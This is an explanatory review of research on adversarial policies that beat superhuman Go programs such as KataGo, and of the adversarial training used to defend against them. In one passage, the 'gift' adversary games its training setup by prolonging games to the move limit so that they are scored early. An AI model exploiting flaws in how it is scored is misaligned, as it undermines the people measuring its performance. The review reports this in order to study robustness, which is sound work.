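To check that the adversary wasn't relying on the rule against passing, Wang and colleagues also ran it against the ordinary KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Ordinary | 1,000 | 97.3% |
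| 1,000,000 | Ordinary | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Ordinary | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough, and the fall from 82% to 72% could be chance. The 72% comes from 36 wins in 50 games, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%. KataGo also had to run many searches in parallel to complete ten million visits in a reasonable time, which makes it somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits in a single search. Even so, ten million visits is about a hundred times what another program, ELF OpenGo, used when it beat leading professionals.

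The cyclic adversary took much more compute to train than the pass adversary, about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Most of that was used to generate games against a KataGo that searched deeply. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo did. A version from earlier in the run, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

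The adversary took a long time to learn an attack that worked against search. After about 220 million training steps, it could beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, by luring it into making huge groups with few liberties, but it won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. These traps closed quickly, so a modest search could detect them in advance. From about 270 million steps the adversary relied mostly on rings, and near 500 million it began to set traps that took longer to close.

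Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture. The average was 6.4 in 25 games where KataGo had relatively little search and 8.4 in 25 games where it had ten million visits. More search does help. KataGo lost ten other games at 1,600 visits after choosing a bad move at a critical moment, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of those positions. But when they gave KataGo a billion visits in five critical positions from games it had lost at a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

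### Losing to beginners

The adversaries did not need to be good at Go to beat KataGo. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat the pass adversary overwhelmingly and beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The team also ran the cyclic adversary for a month on the KGS Go Server, where people play online. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

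This is the non-transitivity that Wang and colleagues were looking for. The test was imperfect because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. The researchers doubted that an accurate model of people would have made much difference, since their adversaries also did worse against KataGo networks they hadn't been trained against. For example, the pass adversary's win rate against the first network in its curriculum fell to about 22% as the adversary specialised in beating the last one.

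### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues next ran the cyclic adversary, without retraining it, against two other strong Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both programs used enough search to play at a superhuman level, and the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. These win rates are low for an attack, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

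Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that other people had set up and that was then the strongest on KGS.

He then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A strong player might give nine stones to a much weaker one. In the nine-stone game, the bot's stones surrounded the start of his inner group from the first move, which made the ring slightly harder to set up. Even after he had encircled the bot's group, his position had many holes, and the bot could easily have saved the group or captured some of his key stones. It did neither, and resigned after losing the group.

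Pelrine's wins are stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the trained adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. He reproduced the attack from a general description, needing only the idea of a ring and enough skill to keep the rest of the board close, so that capturing the ring would win the game. Nobody could have done that if the attack had depended on exact patterns of stones, as an adversarial image can depend on exact pixel values. However, all the programs he beat descend from the same AlphaZero design, and Wang and colleagues noted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

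### Adding meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should have made no difference. If KataGo then played a bad move that it had avoided in the original position, they had found an adversarial example much like those in image recognition.

The difficulty is to say when a stone makes no difference, since every stone on a Go board is plainly visible. Lan and colleagues used a strong program with 800 visits as a judge. Let $V(s)$ be the judge's estimate of the chance of winning from position $s$, and let $F(s,a)$ be the same position with stone $a$ added and the same player to move. The stone counts as meaningless if

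$$|V(s) - V(F(s,a))| \le \eta$$

for some small threshold $\eta$. They also required the added stones to lie inside territory that one player already controlled, where a person could easily see that they were pointless. The judge might be fooled by the same stones as KataGo, so they told it the best move from the original position and made it consider that move.

With two added stones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against several Go networks playing without search. Against KataGo with 50 visits, it produced a losing move in 58% of a set of self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. In one game, Black could kill a large white group with a single move, and KataGo found it. With two stones added at the edges of the board, KataGo saved four black stones instead and let the white group live. Amateur players who reviewed a sample of these examples agreed that the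 move was obviously inferior in 90% of them.

The bad moves have nothing to do with scoring, so Lan and colleagues' objection to the pass attack doesn't apply here. But their attacker edits the board, which an opponent in a real game can't do. Lan and colleagues pointed out that some programs are superhuman with 50 visits, but Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs more than 128 to be superhuman.

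Wang and colleagues also built a test position by hand. Black can always win it with a simple strategy of connecting two black groups whenever White plays between them, and otherwise connecting any two groups that are still separate. When KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the games as Black. The researchers suspected that it struggled because Black has to follow this strategy for many moves without a mistake.

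### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

KataGo still beats the best human players, which is the usual test of a Go program's strength. Professionals had studied with it for years without noticing the weakness, and a person who doesn't know the trick has almost no chance against it. Yet it loses large groups to threats that a beginner can see, which no human close to its strength would do.

KataGo therefore seems to be superhuman on average but not in the worst case, though this comparison with people is not entirely fair to it. Wang and colleagues noted that people who play a bot online can return as often as they like and adjust their strategy, while the bot stays the same. A professional who lost one ring of stones would watch for the next. Nobody knows how bad the human worst case is, because nobody can play a million games against a human champion who never learns from them.

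These results suggest that a single rating doesn't fully describe a Go player's strength. The cyclic adversary would be the strongest player in the world if it were rated only on its games against KataGo, but its rank based on games against people is 17 kyu.

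## Why self-play left the weakness in place

Self-play training never corrected KataGo's blindness to threats against rings, though a beginner can see them. Self-play ought to remove such a weakness, because when one copy of the program finds a winning trick, the other loses to it, and training corrects the mistake. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have dealt with most exploits that are easy to discover.

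Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is one of the idealised versions of self-play that provably converge. Each player repeatedly finds the exact best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, this averaging stops the players from chasing each other endlessly, because a learner that replies to the whole record switches less and less often as the record grows, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors in it approach a third each.

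KataGo plays against its current network, not an average over its history, and its search doesn't find a best response. The search spends most of its visits on moves that the network rates as likely. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, it will tend to give low probabilities to moves that attack the ring, so neither copy tries them. Hardly any game then ends with the ring's capture, and the training data has few examples that would correct the error. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration and can leave training stuck in a local equilibrium, where small changes to either side's play bring no gain.

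### Transitivity at high levels of skill

Researchers already knew that self-play may fail to converge in non-transitive games, and Wang and colleagues cite Balduzzi and others (2019) for this. But in 2020 Czarnecki and others argued that real-world games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. If so, self-play might cycle among weak strategies early in training but would mostly improve after that, and a player as strong as KataGo would rarely lose to a much weaker one.

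On its strongest reading, Czarnecki's argument implies that a player at KataGo's level is safe against anyone far below it. KataGo's losses to an adversary that amateurs can beat rule that out. They provide less evidence about whether cycles are common among strong players, because the adversary and the amateurs are both weak. The adversary also would not have turned up in ordinary competition, since finding it took a long search aimed at one frozen network. The argument may therefore be right about the players one meets at tournaments but offer no protection against an attacker, who can use any strategy in the game, including very bad ones.

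KataGo's weaknesses also changed as it trained. The adversary that beat the final network did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but poorly against an even earlier one. An adversary trained against that earliest network did poorly against both later ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that networks at different stages of training have different vulnerabilities, so the ring weakness isn't just an early flaw that training failed to remove.

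### Inside KataGo's network

KataGo's forecasts show how badly it misjudges rings. Wang and colleagues scored each forecast by its cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. A 50% forecast scores 0.69. A 99% forecast of victory scores only 0.01 if KataGo wins but 4.6 if it loses, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. In games the adversary won, KataGo's average loss stayed high for most of the game and came close to its self-play level only 40 to 50 moves from the end.

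In one randomly chosen game, the victim's forecast swung wildly between moves 248 and 272. The players were in a *ko* fight, where they take turns recapturing a stone at the same place. The adversary's forecasts changed much more slowly and were less confident.

To find where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on a position where the victim's stones formed a ring with those on the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. Each layer of the network holds a stack of grids, called channels, with one number for every point on the board. The activations for the two positions were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed sharply in a few channels at layer 26.

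The researchers then showed the same intact ring to the original network and to a later one that had trained on ring positions. The differences again appeared in those few channels, in a pattern similar to the one produced by breaking the ring. This suggests that the channels are related to the weakness, but it is a correlation. To show that they cause the misjudgement, researchers would have to change them directly and see whether the forecast changes too. Wang and colleagues presented the result as a lead for further work.

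### A liberty count that fails on rings

David Wu proposed a specific mechanism for KataGo's trouble with rings in a comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer updates a point using only the points immediately around it. Information about a distant stone therefore has to pass from neighbour to neighbour through many layers. Wu compared this to a game of telephone. (KataGo also has a step called global pooling, which gives every point a summary of the whole board, but such a summary doesn't identify which liberties belong to which string.)

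Wu suggested that the network learns to count a string's liberties by passing partial counts along the stones. One way to write this is

$$m_{i \to j} = \ell(i) + \sum_{k \in N(i) \setminus \{j\}} m_{k \to i}$$

Here $\ell(i)$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of friendly stones touching it, and $m_{i \to j}$ is the count it passes to its neighbour $j$. Each stone adds its own liberties to the counts arriving from its other neighbours, then passes on the total. On a string that branches but never loops, every count starts at a tip and travels inwards, so each stone ends up with the right total. (If two stones share a liberty, the method also needs a small correction, which Wu allowed for.)

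On a ring, the counts keep circulating. For example, if the 12 stones enclosing a two-by-two area have four liberties in all, each touching one stone, then after 12 rounds of passing, a stone with no liberty of its own has received all four from each direction, for a count of eight. After 24 rounds, the count is 16. A network that made this mistake on a large ring would treat a group in danger as perfectly safe, which fits KataGo's confidence just before it loses such a group.

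To count correctly, the network has to keep track of which points it has already included. Code for exploring a maze has a similar problem. It is shorter without a list of places already visited, but then it works only in mazes without loops. Wu argued that the correct method would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, for very little benefit. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and need only a few layers to recognise. But he estimated that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually reported in the Go news.

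Some of the evidence for this is direct. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself but the inner group stayed surrounded. KataGo then judged them correctly. It made no difference whether the surrounding group's liberties lay outside the ring or between it and the inner group. Another participant in the discussion had doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems with interior liberties. Wu answered that this supported the theory, since KataGo handles interior liberties but fails when there is a large ring. He also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three made the same mistake.

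These tests show that the ring matters, but not that the network counts liberties in this way. Wu was over 70% confident, and only in the general idea that convolutions and scarce data together explain the weakness. The adversary's forecasts cast doubt on any claim that convolutional networks can't recognise rings, because its network is also convolutional and was less confidently wrong about them than KataGo's. But it may only have learned that KataGo tends to lose from such positions.

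Another commenter pointed out that a flaw in the network and a failure of self-play could reinforce each other. Suppose a convolutional network can't represent rings in general but can learn to defend against a ring in the top left corner. An opponent would then switch to the top right. The network would learn to defend there and forget how to defend the top left, and the cycle could continue around the board forever, as in rock-paper-scissors.

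### A Go program without convolutions

All the Go programs known to have the weakness used convolutional networks, so Tseng and colleagues built one with a vision transformer instead. In a vision transformer, each point on the board can draw on information from any other point within a single layer, so the network doesn't have to relay a liberty count from stone to stone. They trained the program with a recipe similar to KataGo's, using only games it had played against itself so that it couldn't learn habits from a convolutional program.

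The strongest version had 16 layers and took 563 V100 days to train. It was weaker than a convolutional program with the same amount of computation per move, but Tseng and colleagues estimated that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. They based this estimate on its games against KataGo, people on the KGS server, and professionals, whom it beat in two of three games. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman at that setting.

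The researchers then trained the cyclic adversary further against this new program. It won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. It still captured rings, though it tended to put smaller groups inside them and leave less open space on the board. A human expert could also carry out this attack.

The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. That is a low rate, but the adversary presumably didn't win those games by playing good Go. The transformer even misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

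The weakness therefore doesn't require convolutions, though Tseng and colleagues added that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might still avoid it. The experiment undermines the idea that passing information between neighbouring points causes the problem by itself. It doesn't refute every part of Wu's theory, because a transformer could in principle learn a similar faulty shortcut if the shortcut is easier to learn than the correct rule and almost always gives the right answer.

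A different experiment suggests that the network's design still matters. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a purely convolutional network with a hybrid that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The hybrid recognised rings with a mean squared error of 1.07, against 2.58 for the convolutional network. On 24 games from the cyclic adversary, the hybrid cut what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. But they did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, and Tseng's transformer also looked fairly safe until someone trained an adversary against it.

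Ju and colleagues found a similar improvement with ladders. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a string of stones, which zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge or a friendly stone. Beginners learn to follow a ladder to its end, but AlphaZero-style programs have had trouble with them. The hybrid recognised 80% of ladders in a collection of human games, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. KataGo's developers had handled ladders by giving the network a hand-designed input that marks stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, but nobody had thought to add a similar input for rings.

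In 2026 KataGo's developers released transformer networks of their own. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks play much better at nearly the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. That supersedes Tseng's finding that transformers were the weaker choice, but the claim is about ordinary play, not new adversaries.

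### Self-play or too few examples

With convolutions largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspected either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general, and considered self-play the more likely cause. Ju's experiment is some evidence against this, because both of its 19 by 19 Go networks learned from a million games between strong human players instead of from self-play, and the convolutional one still did badly against rings. Human games also contain very few large rings, so a lack of examples may be what these networks share with KataGo.

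Wu moved towards this view after seeing the transformer result. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post announcing Tseng's findings, he argued that rings are too rare in self-play for a network to learn them well and too varied for a few examples to be enough. A ring may be large or small, and solid or loosely connected. It may have an eye, or be racing to capture another group outside it. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and there can be another ring within the ring. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces huge numbers of them. The lessons a network learns from those fights don't seem to carry over well to rings, so an adversary needs to find only one kind of ring that the network handles badly.

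Another weakness that Tseng and colleagues found in KataGo fits this explanation, though it involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. The network receives this rule as an input, along with a mark on every move the rule forbids, yet its forecasts didn't change when Wu changed the version of the rule in these positions. He thinks this is because the choice of repetition rule almost never matters, and because similar shapes occur in ordinary games where giving away the stones is harmless. If he is right, the network has learned a generalisation that is nearly always true but fails in these positions.

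Self-play and scarce data are compatible explanations, because self-play may itself produce few games in the situations that a network avoids or misjudges. A more decisive experiment would hold the network's design constant and compare ordinary self-play with training that keeps searching for opponents that beat the network.

### Hidden weaknesses in other games

Strong results have also hidden mistakes by programs that play games other than Go. Husna (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, describes an earlier study of Awari, a game of moving seeds around a row of pits, in which researchers compared the best programs with a database of perfect play. Two programs that people had assumed were almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. An opponent would still have needed to find a way to exploit these errors.

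Automated search has also found weaknesses in TiZero, then one of the best agents for a video football game. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, divided the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, then repeatedly altered starting positions and kept those from which TiZero did worst compared with a reference agent. Looking for the worst position in every cell produces varied failures, whereas a single trained adversary tends to settle on one. One of the failures involved the offside rule. But the search changes the starting position and doesn't train an opponent, so it doesn't show that someone could steer TiZero into these positions during a match.

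In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) let the attacker remove some of the victim's legal moves. In the largest of several simplified poker games, the victim lost an average of 0.09 a hand with all its moves available, 0.63 when Kujur removed moves at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which to remove. This attack isn't an adversarial policy, since an ordinary opponent can't forbid moves, and even a perfect player might lose heavily with its moves restricted this way.

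Kujur also claims that self-play makes the attack more damaging. In the smallest poker game, the victim lost 0.975 a hand when it trained by self-play and 0.841 when its opponent stayed fixed. But the margins of error were 0.09 and 0.36, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study does little to explain why KataGo overlooks rings.

### Alternatives to plain self-play

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. suggest replacing plain self-play with methods designed to produce agents that are harder to exploit, but neither team tested any of these methods in Go.

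Population methods keep many opponents instead of one. The best-known general version is policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It starts with a small collection of policies, plays them against each other, and calculates an equilibrium mixture, meaning the mixture that would be safest if the collection contained every possible strategy. It then trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection, and repeats. An agent that learned to beat the mixture with rings would stay in the collection, so later agents would have to deal with it. In self-play, a trick can disappear from training as soon as the current network stops using it.

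Regret minimisation keeps a single strategy but records what each alternative would have earned. If $R(a)$ is the total extra payoff that a player would have received by always choosing action $a$, the player next chooses $a$ with probability

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}$$

Suppose a player's first choice is rock and it loses to paper. The player's regret for each alternative is how much better it would have scored, which is 2 for scissors, which would have won, and 1 for paper, which would have tied. In the next round the player chooses scissors with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third. If both players keep adding up their regrets and choosing this way, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps these totals for every decision in a game, and a program based on it beat professional poker players.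 But Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to use in games with as many positions as Go.

DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, changes the rewards during training to penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy. This makes the two sides' policies converge instead of cycling. The policy they converge to becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. Stratego's game tree is about $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so size alone doesn't rule out this approach.

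All of these methods give stronger theoretical grounds for expecting low exploitability than plain self-play does, but the theory mostly assumes exact calculations that a neural network can only approximate. Beating professionals doesn't show that a system is hard to exploit, since KataGo could do that too. The agents in a population may also share a weakness, as KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo did, unless some of them train specifically to exploit the others. That takes a lot of computing power. Training the cyclic adversary took about 14% as much as training KataGo, and PSRO would need to train a new opponent in every round.

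## Attempts to make Go programs robust

PSRO and similar methods would replace self-play. Keeping self-play and adding training on the known attack is simpler, and Go seems a favourable place to try this. An attacker can only make legal moves, and a person can easily teach a novice to defend against the cyclic attack. Perfect play also leaves an attacker nothing to exploit, so making a program safer need not make it weaker. For these reasons, Tseng and colleagues thought Go should be easier to defend than image classifiers or language models.

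### Three standards of robustness

Since nobody can calculate perfect play in Go, some opponent could probably beat any program. Tseng and colleagues therefore set three more modest standards.

Human robustness means that a program never makes a losing blunder that a person would have avoided. The researchers imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer has to choose the moments because a person wouldn't know when the program was about to blunder. The better result must be intentional so that lucky habits don't count. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but may remove stones that an adversary could use later, and they would lose this protection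 as they improved.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of producing a successful attacker. For a victim $\pi_v$ and a target win rate $w$, it is

$$C_w(\pi_v) = \min_{\pi_a} \left\{ \text{training cost of } \pi_a \;:\; \Pr(\pi_a \text{ beats } \pi_v) \ge w \right\}$$

The minimum is the lowest training compute for any adversary that uses no more computation per move than the victim. Each successful attack sets an upper limit on this minimum, since another attack might need less. Tseng and colleagues usually give the minimum as a percentage of the compute used to train the victim. For a 50% win rate, it can't exceed 100%, because an attacker could repeat the victim's training and win half the games.

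Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results improve when it searches more. The baseline is the program's results against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program needs more search to beat an adversary than to beat this copy, search isn't correcting its mistakes efficiently.

### Training KataGo on ring positions

In December 2022, after Wang and colleagues told them about the cyclic attack, KataGo's developers began positional adversarial training. They started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. The current network played both sides as usual. When one side captured a ring of stones that the network had predicted would survive, training on the result helped correct such predictions. Online players kept finding other kinds of ring that KataGo handled badly, so the developers added those too, and the share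 of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

After several hundred million training steps, KataGo rarely lost to the original adversary. KataGo's developer reported in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the latest network had improved a lot on these positions. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without using search.

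Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The defence had roughly halved the win rate at that level of search against an attacker who could adapt.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next attacked the strongest KataGo network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the one from May. To encourage exploration, they resumed training from an early version of the cyclic adversary that did not yet rely on rings.

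The adversary learned to exploit KataGo's tendency to give away two stones when the repetition rule forbids the recapture. In this gift attack, the adversary arranges its stones so that the exchange also brings one of its dead groups back to life. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, and Tseng and colleagues estimated that this network was superhuman at 64 visits or more. Training the adversary, including the early version it started from, took about 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

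The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, David Wu explained that the mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about rings. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so training on rings probably did not create the weakness.

The gift adversary also exploited a flaw in its own training setup. Training games ended after 900 moves, and the software then scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with *ko* fights until they reached this limit, where it might win from a position it would have lost if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues began counting such games as losses, which cut the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%. They then penalized these games more than the heaviest possible defeat, and the adversary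 stopped stalling.

### New cyclic attacks on KataGo

The December 2023 network was also still vulnerable to rings. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it in turn against 17 newer networks that KataGo's developers had released between August and December. It then won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. An attacker could evidently keep up with a victim that was still learning, although KataGo was not yet training on this adversary's games.

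This adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspected that training had taught KataGo to resist many versions of the attack, and that the adversary had therefore specialised in one that still worked.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero (over 200 games), and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

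Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, against the May 2024 network. It built larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its training used 9% as much compute as KataGo's in total, but most of that went into the earlier adversaries it was trained from. The additional training took only 293 V100 days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim, and the adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped.

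KataGo's adversarial training worked well against attacks that were in its training data, but much less well against variations of them. This probably wasn't a full test of adversarial training, because the developers cared mostly about ordinary playing strength and so used few adversarial games. They also added new attacks only when someone found them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough version, iterated adversarial training, in which they alternately trained a victim and an adversary. Gleave and colleagues had proposed something similar after their retrained robots lost to new attacks. The first victim was the 2022 KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, and the first adversary was the one that had beaten it. Each round had two steps:

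1. The victim trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising. These games made up 18% of the total, and the rest were self-play.
2. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the improved victim, which began with little search and searched more as the adversary got better.

The victim played the adversary directly, so nobody had to understand the attack or write positions by hand. The 18% share was a compromise. In preliminary tests, using much more adversarial data often made the program play noticeably worse against its original self, while using much less slowed down its learning. (The victim learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own against the adversary, so self-play supplied about 90% of the training data.)

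In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries played badly by ordinary standards, and it remained easy to beat when it used very little search.

Each new adversary used rings differently. One built a small living group inside the victim's ring, and the next built a very large group there. Some later ones first took territory, then let the victim invade it and close the ring. Two others used *ko* fights inside the ring. The last built a small diamond of stones, which the victim surrounded with a square. These attacks are much the same to a person, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others, but the victim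 had to learn them separately.

Tseng and colleagues trained the ninth adversary for longer, and it beat all the victims, including the ones that had seemed safer. Against the final victim, it won 59% of games when the victim searched 4,096 positions a move and 42% at 65,536. The defence had seemed to be improving because the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the victim searched even 16 positions a move, but those adversaries had probably just got stuck in training.

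The final victim was also a weaker Go player than the original KataGo network, which beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The gap of roughly 115 Elo points still leaves the final victim far above any human. Some of the loss in strength may have come from other changes to the training, since the researchers had switched off several of KataGo's usual self-play features to keep the experiment simple.

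### Attacking the final victim from outside

The ninth adversary had an advantage that an outside attacker would lack, because its training continued from adversaries that had already faced every earlier version of the victim. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final version.

For one of these, they again started from the early version of the cyclic adversary that didn't rely on rings. It still learned to build rings, in an unusually complicated form. The adversary leaves many of its stones in *atari*, where the victim could capture them on its next move. It also leads the victim to hold its ring together with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. The connection is normally strong because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play at the other. The adversary finally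 surrounds the ring and threatens to cut one of these joints. The victim protects the joint with a move that fills its own last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in *atari*.

This atari adversary won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits and 4% when the victim used 4,096. Training it took less than 5% as much compute as training the victim. The other outside adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and learned to pass for its first few moves before building a ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

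The only adversary that beat the final victim at deep search came from the defenders' own training process. The final victim is an improvement over the original KataGo network, which an adversary trained from scratch could beat even at ten million visits. But the failure of two outside attacks doesn't show that a third would fail. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether the atari adversary had reached its limit or would suddenly improve with more training, as the original cyclic adversary had.

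The researchers also couldn't explain what makes an attack work against deep search. None of the adversaries they trained against these KataGo-based victims had faced more than 1,024 visits in training, yet some did well at 65,536. Three that did well were trained further from adversaries that could already beat a program using a lot of search. The gift and atari adversaries, which started from the early version, did not do well. But the adversary that passes at the start also failed, even though it began from a strong attacker. Starting from KataGo's own network, a strong Go player, didn't help either, as the new adversary's win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

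### The results side by side

The table shows each adversary's win rate and the compute used to train it, as a share of the compute used to train its victim. If an adversary was trained further from an earlier one, its figure includes the earlier training.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
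| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, one fixed shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, one fixed shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, large rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, large rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
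| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Passing at the start | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Passing at the start | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the original attack took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues put it at 10% because they use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

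None of the defended programs was as robust as a human player. An amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured, or by not giving away the two stones. A human expert could carry out several of the attacks without a computer.

Results on the other two standards were more mixed. The strongest cyclic adversaries held up against extra search better than a copy of the victim would have, so search was still a poor defense against rings, though a fairly good one against the gift and atari attacks. Attacks that survive deep search also came to require more compute. The original took 2,223 V100 days to train, the one with large rings 3,671, and the ninth adversary 7,337. The two outside attacks on the final victim took about as much compute as the original or less, but they worked only when the victim's search was limited.

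Comparing the atari adversary's training compute with the final victim's total makes the defence look worse than it was, because most of that total went into learning to play Go. Of the victim's 28,296 V100 days, 21,681 went into training the original KataGo network. The defence took about 6,600, including the training of the adversaries the victim practised against. The atari adversary took 1,401 V100 days, which is 5% of the victim's total but about 21% of the compute used for the defence.

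### Why attackers had the advantage

Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the balance favours attackers, although this difference seems to favour the defender, since stopping any particular attack took much less compute than finding it.

Their reason is that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. What the victim learned from one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to the next, so the defender had to find each new kind before training against it. The computing power needed to find these attacks limited the number of rounds. The researchers stopped training several adversaries early because of the expense, and they ran out of computing power before they could train a victim against the ninth.

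A defender could still win if attackers ran out of new attacks. Tseng and colleagues thought it might be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it against a large enough collection of attacks. Wu's account of the many kinds of ring suggests that this collection would have to be very large, and after nine rounds there was no clear sign that the adversaries were running out of variations. But nine rounds is not many. If finding each attack had taken as few resources as stopping it, the same budget would have covered more than eighty rounds.

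The researchers therefore suggested looking for ways to generate attacks that take less computation, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations directly instead of searching for moves that produce the same effect. They also suggested letting the victim keep learning while in use, so that it could adapt to an opponent that was still developing an attack. All the adversaries in this study trained against a frozen victim, except in one case where the victim was updated periodically. The study includes no Go experiments that support either idea.

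### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. In May 2024, its developers began releasing a larger and stronger series of networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because they would have had to rework their software. According to the KataGo training site, the first official release to support the new transformer networks came out on 29 July 2026. On 25 August, the developers announced that self-play would soon switch to these networks. By mid-September, they reported that training was going well, although they suspected that technical problems were making the transformers weaker than they should be.

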